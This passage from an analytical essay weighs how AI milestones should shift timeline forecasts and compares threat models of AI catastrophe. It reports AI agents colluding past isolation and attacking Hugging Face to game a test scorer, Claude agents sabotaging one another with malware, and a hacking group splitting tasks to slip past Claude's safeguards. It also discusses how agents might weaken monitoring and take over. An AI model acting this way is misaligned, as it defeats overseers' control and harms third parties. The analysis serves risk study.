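Suppose instead that the passes depend on whether there is a boom in targeted engineering. During a boom, each of the five milestones has a 90% chance of being passed, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. The chance of a boom is 50% under Soon, 25% under Distant and 62.5% under Piecemeal, which keeps the chance of any single pass the same as before. Five passes now lower the probability of Distant only to 31%, and the probability of general capability within ten years rises to 46%. A single pass had already raised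 it to 44%. The other four add only two percentage points because, once a pass or two have shown that there is a boom, the forecaster expects the rest.

Real passes often share a cause of this kind. Wiblin says that in late 2025 AI companies made coding agents their top priority for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and that these companies tend to make very large gains in any narrow skill they concentrate on. New records in programming, computer security and machine-learning engineering may therefore all result from one decision about training, and a forecaster should update on that decision's success only once.

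Passing later milestones is more informative when the common cause, a boom in engineering, doesn't explain it. Examples would be success at a task with no automatic check, or a sharp fall in the engineering needed for each new task. A boom should increase the total work on milestones without reducing the work each one takes.

The tests themselves pose a similar risk. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher lists "Believing the current benchmark is the last one" as a common error. Someone who makes this error with each new benchmark will make a large update whenever one is beaten, and these updates will add up to far more than the evidence supports.

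### Greenblatt's two revisions

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt, who built the six-day ARC system, gave a 25% probability that AI would be able to automate all of AI research and development by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. He also lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He explains both changes in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

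A forecaster can lengthen a timeline after a year of faster progress if they had expected even more. In 2025, models' time horizon at 50% success on METR's software tasks was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was plausible because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training larger models, and these efforts had produced no very large jump. He now gave only about a 25% chance that models would be 80% reliable at month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and he thought getting from there to full automation would take much longer.

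In early 2026 he changed his mind again, after new models had repeatedly done better than he expected and he had seen AI complete very large software projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, perhaps 26%, which is almost exactly his estimate from the start of 2025.

In all of those projects, the AI could check its own work easily and cheaply. It could write tests, run its program on them, fix what failed and repeat. A bad decision rarely ruined the project, because later tests usually exposed it. For such projects that also needed few new ideas, Greenblatt estimated that models could complete half of the tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. He had expected this limit to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was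 about 20 times as long.

He distinguished these projects from tasks that a company can score during training but that the AI can't easily check while it works, and from tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thought the AI's ability to check its own work mattered more than the company's ability to score the task. A milestone reached on a test that gives instant feedback may therefore not predict success even on other tasks that companies can train their models on.

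Greenblatt tried his software for coordinating AI agents on several projects. On two pieces of software that might have taken people 3 to 30 years, the agents seemed to do 3 to 12 months' worth of work. On a difficult problem in AI research, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, so they spent most of their time on small adjustments. He thought this kind of judgement was improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skill.

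He also thought that little of current AI research consists of work that AI can easily check, so the update needs some explanation. He gave several reasons:

- He had not expected AI to manage such difficult projects yet, so their success was evidence about its overall ability.
- Progress on these projects seemed to be accelerating, because an AI that can recover from its mistakes can keep working for as long as the project needs. The same might happen later with other tasks.
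- Very cheap software engineering could speed up AI research, although other parts of the research would soon limit the gain.
- Better general-purpose harnesses would probably get more out of existing models.

Only the first two are direct evidence about general capability. The third would hold even if these skills never transferred to anything else, because a narrow tool for software development can shorten timelines by helping people build something more general. Chess programs did not help in this way. People who hold the low-evidence view therefore need an exception for targeted solutions that are useful in AI research.

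Greenblatt's percentages can be converted into likelihood ratios:

| Forecast | Before | After | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt in 2025, full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.53 |
| Greenblatt in 2025, the same by the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Greenblatt in 2026, the same by the end of 2028 | 15% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Christiano's planned update, transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 |

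Each of Greenblatt's ratios covers everything he learned over several months, while Christiano's covers only one medal, so Christiano planned to give the medal a lot of weight by comparison. The ratios' precision is misleading because Greenblatt says his views are unstable and changed noticeably within a single week.

### Other revisions in 2026

Most other forecasters who published revisions in 2026 also shortened their timelines. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, had expected the best model to have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's tasks, again at 50% success, by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She decided this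 prediction had failed after AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she says the result was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The evidence included the annualized revenue of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Revenue is harder than a benchmark score to raise through targeted engineering, because customers choose the tasks. But it shows the value of one skill, and a company can earn a lot from a good programming tool that does little else. The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026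 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines only slightly.

More people revised their timelines after the METR report on Anthropic that had impressed Christiano. The report supported Anthropic's claim that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed over the previous 6 to 12 months. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks people should have made them months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of development, and anyone who believed them would have expected the report's findings. This criticism is fair to people who already trusted the companies. Someone who suspected the companies of exaggerating had good reason to wait for outsiders to examine the data.

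### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, shortened his timelines by about a year in July 2026. He listed five reasons, including useful AI agents and Anthropic's revenue. He did not update on OpenAI's announcement in May that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about how often points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

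The model was an ordinary language model that used no mathematical software, so this was a pass by a general system. In the illustrative calculation, that kind of pass raised the chance of general capability within ten years to 65%. Wiblin gave the result almost no weight because he already expected AI to be superhuman at mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. OpenAI also hadn't said how much computing power it had spent on other open problems without success. He would have been more impressed by sudden insights of a kind nobody trains models to have.

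Wiblin's main evidence for longer timelines came from tasks with slow and unclear feedback. Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Both businesses did operate, however, and many cafés run by people also fail. Wiblin said that if AI-run shops began to make a profit and compete with human managers, he would take it as strong evidence that AI was close to doing whole jobs. Somebody could target this milestone too, by building a harness that was good only for running cafés.

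Christiano drew a different conclusion from mathematics in November. AI had produced a surge of results in a single month that he argued surpassed the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also attracts much more attention and investment.

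Part of this disagreement comes from timing, since Wiblin recorded his view before the October results. The rest depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. If the resemblance is close, success in mathematics could come shortly before rapid progress in AI, even if neither skill helped with a task like running a café. Greenblatt's trials suggest a large difference in early 2026, when AI did months of work on easily checked software but only days of work on an AI research problem. The METR report is more direct evidence than theorems are, because it concerns the speed of AI research itself.

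### Which date a pass should move

Forecasts for "AI" can have very different dates because they cover different amounts of work. Greenblatt's median is early 2031 for what he calls parity in AI research, the point at which the leading company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for a similar standard that also covers mining, manufacturing, military strategy and much else is late 2034. Cotra's comparable dates are early 2030 and mid-2032. A targeted solution for software should affect the earlier dates most, and it affects the later ones mainly by speeding up the research that leads to them.

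The gap between a forecaster's median dates for two events can be longer than the delay the forecaster expects between them. Greenblatt's median for an AI that beats top experts at essentially all remote work is about 3.5 years after his median for parity in AI research. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects a typical delay of only about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances push the later median back by more than the typical delay. If a targeted pass made early parity more likely, the broader milestone could therefore come sooner than the gap between the medians suggests.

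The wording of a forecast can also exclude one of the two routes to general capability. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, and its rules require a single unified system instead of a set of programs that each do one of the listed tasks. Forecasters there moved their predicted date later between August 2025 and July 2026, while in 2026 Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Wiblin moved theirs earlier. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because someone who came to expect many narrow solutions might reasonably predict a later date for the unified system and an earlier one for automating most office work.

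## What the two views imply for threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI development could lead to catastrophe. In the illustrative forecast above, a targeted pass that took few resources and one that took many had the same effect on the expected date of general capability, but opposite effects on how likely it was to arrive as a collection of narrow systems. That difference matters more for threat models than for dates, because one system that can do everything is dangerous in different ways from thousands of narrow systems that can do everything together.

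### Four accounts of catastrophe

In one account, a single general agent escapes control during a hard takeoff. For this to happen, the agent must have goals that conflict with ours, have abilities broad enough to plan, persuade and acquire resources, and improve too fast for anyone to respond. This could happen even if people hadn't used AI widely beforehand.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano called the picture of a sudden AI catastrophe a stereotype and thought that failure would probably be slower. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. It can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and an automated police force could reduce reports by suppressing complaints. At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures, but this would become too hard for them as AI did more of society's reasoning. Christiano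 thought there might never be a clear point when people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a broader account of how people could lose influence. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on that pay, account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work, much less money would reach workers. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some states that depend on oil. People might remain comfortable but lose their say in what the economy produces, or AI companies might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford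 necessities.

For this account to hold, AI must replace people in nearly all kinds of work, anyone who keeps people in charge must lose out to competitors, and the change must be hard to reverse. The account doesn't require a jump in capability or an AI that wants power. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the result to delegating the world's work to 100 billion new employees. Together they would be much more powerful than humanity, and almost none of them would want people to undo the change.

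Catastrophe could also come from interactions among many AI systems, even if each one seemed safe alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and others, divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Anderson describes an example of conflict in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anthropic told several Claude agents working on the same software to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

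In the more dangerous version in Christiano's essay, training might produce some systems that seek influence. These would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence, and they would behave usefully as long as people could replace them. Once society depended on AI too heavily to recover from a widespread failure, they would have less reason to cooperate. A war or a serious cyberattack might then cause some systems to fail, which would disrupt others.

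Some accounts of interaction failures don't involve influence-seeking. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else. One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient. It isn't obvious when such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders, unless the AI was already pursuing something else.

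Finally, a capability can do serious harm without being general. An attacker needs only the relevant capability, such as skill at hacking or designing pathogens, and a motive. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. As Anderson explains, the group had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. This got around safeguards that examined each task separately. Claude is a general model, but the group did not need most of its abilities.

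These threat models overlap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, but also as non-linear. Small disruptions weaken society until some event sets off a catastrophe, which might look sudden to the people living through it.

### How a targeted pass changes the balance

Under the strictest form of the low-evidence view, reaching a milestone through targeted engineering is equally likely whatever form general capability will take. So a forecaster who thought a hard takeoff was the most likely catastrophe before Deep Blue's victory should still have thought it the most likely afterwards, by about the same margin.

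The view needs an exception for milestones that are dangerous in themselves. A program that can only find flaws in software may provide no evidence about how near general AI is, but its owner can use it to start breaking into computers today. Reaching a milestone in hacking or biology through targeted engineering therefore directly raises the risk of harm from that narrow capability.

On the many-solutions view, forecasters should shift probability from hard takeoff towards the other threat models when developers reach a milestone with a small amount of targeted engineering. If most work will go to a growing collection of narrow systems, forecasters should worry less about any one system's goals and more about how the systems affect each other, how far people depend on them and who can misuse them.

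The three hypotheses from the illustrative forecast can show how large this shift might be. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe through a hard takeoff is 10% under Soon, 5% under Distant and 1% under Piecemeal. Suppose that the other three threat models together have chances of 5%, 5% and 10%. These numbers are invented too:

| Evidence | Hard takeoff | Other three threat models | Hard takeoff's share of the total |
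|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 6.0% | 49% |
| Cheap targeted pass | 5.6% | 6.4% | 47% |
| Costly targeted pass | 6.7% | 5.6% | 55% |
| Pass by a general system | 8.2% | 5.6% | 59% |

One milestone reached through targeted engineering lowers hard takeoff's share by only two percentage points, even though these assumptions make the other catastrophes twice as likely under Piecemeal as under Soon. Five independent milestones reached this way would lower the share to 36%, but such milestones often have a common cause, so the real change would usually be smaller.

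Two of the threat models also fit the many-solutions view less well than they first appear to. Earlier automation took over particular tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may compete with people across nearly all mental work. Narrow solutions that covered 80% of tasks and then stopped would look more like earlier automation, and people would keep much of their influence through the remaining 20%. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Someone who combines the many-solutions view with gradual disempowerment therefore has to expect narrow solutions to keep arriving until they cover almost all tasks.

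Christiano's influence-seeking systems also need considerable breadth. He describes them as understanding the world in detail and adapting their behaviour to reach their goals, which a chess program or a program that only sorts invoices can't do. He argued that such reasoning could be spread across an economy of interacting agents rather than contained in one computer. But if each agent is narrow, we still need an explanation of how the collection comes to have a goal. The many-solutions view fits more easily with Christiano's first problem, in which systems pursue measures that no longer match what people want, because even a narrow system can do that.

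### Why Christiano expected the opposite update

Some well-informed people think targeted successes are evidence for a hard takeoff. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that an early gold medal might raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, slightly more than the ratio of 2 implied by his planned update on timelines.

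His reason was that a medal would suggest that "sociological facts and engineering effort" limit takeoff, rather than "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". If capability depends mainly on scale, it can grow only as fast as companies can build data centres and train larger models, and outsiders can watch them do it. If it depends mainly on engineering, a determined team might unlock a lot of capability that had been available for years but nobody had worked to get.

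The medal that Google and OpenAI earned in 2025 was weaker evidence for this than the one he had imagined. It came in the last of the four years, and the models failed on the hardest problem. OpenAI also credited general advances in training and in the use of computing power, which are closer to scaling than to a burst of work on olympiad mathematics.

Yudkowsky had drawn a similar conclusion from AlphaGo. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. Someone could have listed its technical predecessors and found steady progress, but a graph of how well Go programs played would not have been smooth. A general AI might likewise need only one more small addition. According to the same page, this argument would not persuade Hanson, who saw Go as one narrow technology.

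Ngo also took the solved challenges to suggest that AI progress would be less abrupt, but he still saw a danger from general agents. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that most of his probability of catastrophe came from general AI trained by open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system pursues broad goals over long periods instead of completing bounded tasks. He thought this was a long way off, mainly because feedback from the real world is slow. He expected that by then people would have seen more convincing examples of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions and would take the risk more seriously.

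| Person | Observation | Inference | Threat model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in advance | An AI wins an early Olympiad gold | Engineering effort limits capability more than scale does | Hard takeoff |
| Yudkowsky | AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with little new technology | A small addition can cause a large jump | Hard takeoff |
| Hanson | Programs mastered Go | Go is one narrow technology, and broad ability needs many | Any except hard takeoff |
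| Ngo | Narrow systems solved several grand challenges | AI will surpass people at many jobs before it is general | A general agent, after years of warning |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Specialised agents are cheap and can delegate to each other | General capability may first appear in a network | Interaction failures |

### Whether jumps add up

The direction of the update depends mainly on one premise, which is whether a single piece of engineering can improve many abilities at once.

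Suppose AI has to master 1,000 tasks over ten years, and goes from useless to excellent at each of them overnight. If each task needs its own engineering and the breakthroughs come at random times, AI will master about 100 tasks a year, and nearly always between 70 and 130. Each task has a sudden breakthrough, as Go did with AlphaGo, but overall capability grows smoothly. If all 1,000 tasks depend on the same missing component, AI masters none of them until somebody builds it, and then masters them all together. An observer who has seen only one breakthrough can't tell which case they are in.

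Hanson's inference makes sense if general ability works as in the first world, and Christiano and Yudkowsky's does if it works as in the second. The uneven results of the transfer experiments described above support something in between.

Even if each task needs separate engineering, capability could arrive suddenly if AI did the engineering. The highest earlier estimate for automating every listed American job was 54,500 person-years. Working at a human pace, 100,000 copies of an AI engineer would finish in about six and a half months if they could divide the work freely. Tasks that depend on slow experiments or months of dealing with customers would delay them. But a forecaster who expects a gradual transition because each task needs its own solution is also assuming that engineering labour will stay scarce.

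### Many copies of one model

Companies often use copies of one general model for separate jobs, such as answering customers, writing software and checking invoices. All the copies share any flaws the model has, even though the arrangement looks like a collection of narrow services and each copy may have its own harness and permissions.

Imagine 1,000 systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in some unusual situation. If they are independent, about 10 will fail, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in a million. If they are identical copies in identical situations, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a disaster that requires many systems to fail at once is far more likely with the copies.

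Such a failure may also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that agents built on one model can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and a person may take their agreement as confirmation. Using another copy of the model as a checker doesn't solve this. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models, preferably from different families.

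He also argues that copies don't need a secret long-term goal to act together against people. A model might behave well almost everywhere but badly in one kind of situation, such as when it is strongly driven to complete an impossible task. If thousands of copies meet that situation at once, or persuade one another that bad behaviour is justified, the result could be as sudden as a hard takeoff, even without a jump in capability. Finding no stable hidden goal in the model would not rule this out.

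The many-solutions view is therefore right that interactions, dependence and misuse matter in this hybrid case, but the goals and flaws of the underlying model still matter just as much. To tell which threat model applies, a forecaster has to know how many different models are behind the services people use, which can't be learned by counting the services.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Forecasters can compare these accounts with an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills by giving tens of thousands of agents a set of exercises, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI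 models and data.

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They ran large joint projects in which one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

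The incident best fits interaction failures, and collusion in particular. Agents that were supposed to work alone formed a group that achieved things no member could have achieved by itself. Some agents cited others' attacks as a reason to join in. It is less clear how much the group made its members worse. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. He also reports that OpenAI believes its training encouraged the agents to defer to each other, because it had taught them to work under another agent's direction.

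It was also close to the hybrid case. Several models took part, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says one internal research prototype was mainly responsible. Its copies did not all behave alike. Readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quote the reasoning of an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Most of the agents in the test never joined the group, although many may not have come across it.

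Other threat models fit only in part. The agents did the damage through their skill at hacking, as in threat models of harm from a narrow capability, but nobody was misusing them. Gradual loss of influence had little to do with the attack itself, but it has some bearing on the investigation, because people who need AI to find out what AI has done have already lost some of their ability to oversee it. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. In one case described in the readers' comments, the analysing agent failed to make clear that an attacker's behaviour was plainly malicious.

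The agents in the incident were trying to pass a test and their abilities had not suddenly jumped, so it was not a hard takeoff. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The agents involved could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. Governments and armies might depend on the company's systems by then. One commenter asked how a takeover would happen, and doubted that most of the usual candidate mechanisms would be available within six months. Another suggested that the agents had simply tried very hard to complete their tasks.

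Redwood Research makes a related argument that assumes less ambitious agents. Even if today's agents care only about their present tasks, their unsanctioned cooperation could damage security or spread bad habits to later models, which might then attempt a takeover. In both arguments, an interaction failure is the first step towards a catastrophe in which a few very capable systems take control. Evidence for interaction failures therefore isn't always evidence against a takeover.

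All these interpretations are provisional because the investigation was limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied events from 7 to 13 July, and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

### What each threat model predicts

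Forecasters could use future milestones to tell the threat models apart, but only if they say beforehand what each one leads them to expect:

| Threat model | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | One system passes many unrelated milestones within weeks, with little economic change beforehand | Years of very fast economic growth while people remain in control |
| Gradual loss of influence | AI passes milestones one after another, and people's share of income and decisions falls each time | AI does most listed tasks, but people move to new work and keep their share |
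| Interaction failures | Groups of agents behave worse, or can do more harm, than tests of single agents suggest | Tests of single agents keep predicting how groups behave |
| Harm from a narrow capability | Systems become dangerous in one field while still weak in most others | Dangerous skills appear only in systems that are good at nearly everything |

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for signs of this kind in 2021. They settled on an early Olympiad gold, which was more likely in Yudkowsky's abrupt future, and very rapid economic growth, which was more likely in Christiano's gradual one. For growth, Yudkowsky named a doubling of the world economy within four years, before any catastrophe. Christiano offered to concede if growth went from below 10% one year to 50% the next, since that would be too sudden for his view. AI has since reached gold. The rapid growth hasn't happened, but that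 is weak evidence so far, because both of them could expect ordinary growth at this stage.

To detect a gradual loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch is made by people. They also suggest measuring how complex laws have become, since people can't easily influence laws they don't understand. A fall in labour's share wouldn't by itself show that people had lost influence, because they could lose their wages and still control the economy as owners and voters.

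Tests of groups of agents could provide the earliest evidence on interaction failures, but developers rarely run them. Anderson found hardly any in the reports companies publish with new models. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. That counts against the idea that groups are always more capable. However, he expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where attackers need to act before anyone responds.

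When a system passes a milestone in a dangerous field, forecasters could also check how well it does on a fixed set of unrelated tasks. A system that can design pathogens but fails at ordinary tasks, such as planning a holiday, would support the threat model of harm from a narrow capability. If the first systems to reach such milestones are always the best general models, as in much of recent AI progress, then reaching one would also be a reason to worry about what those models could do on their own.
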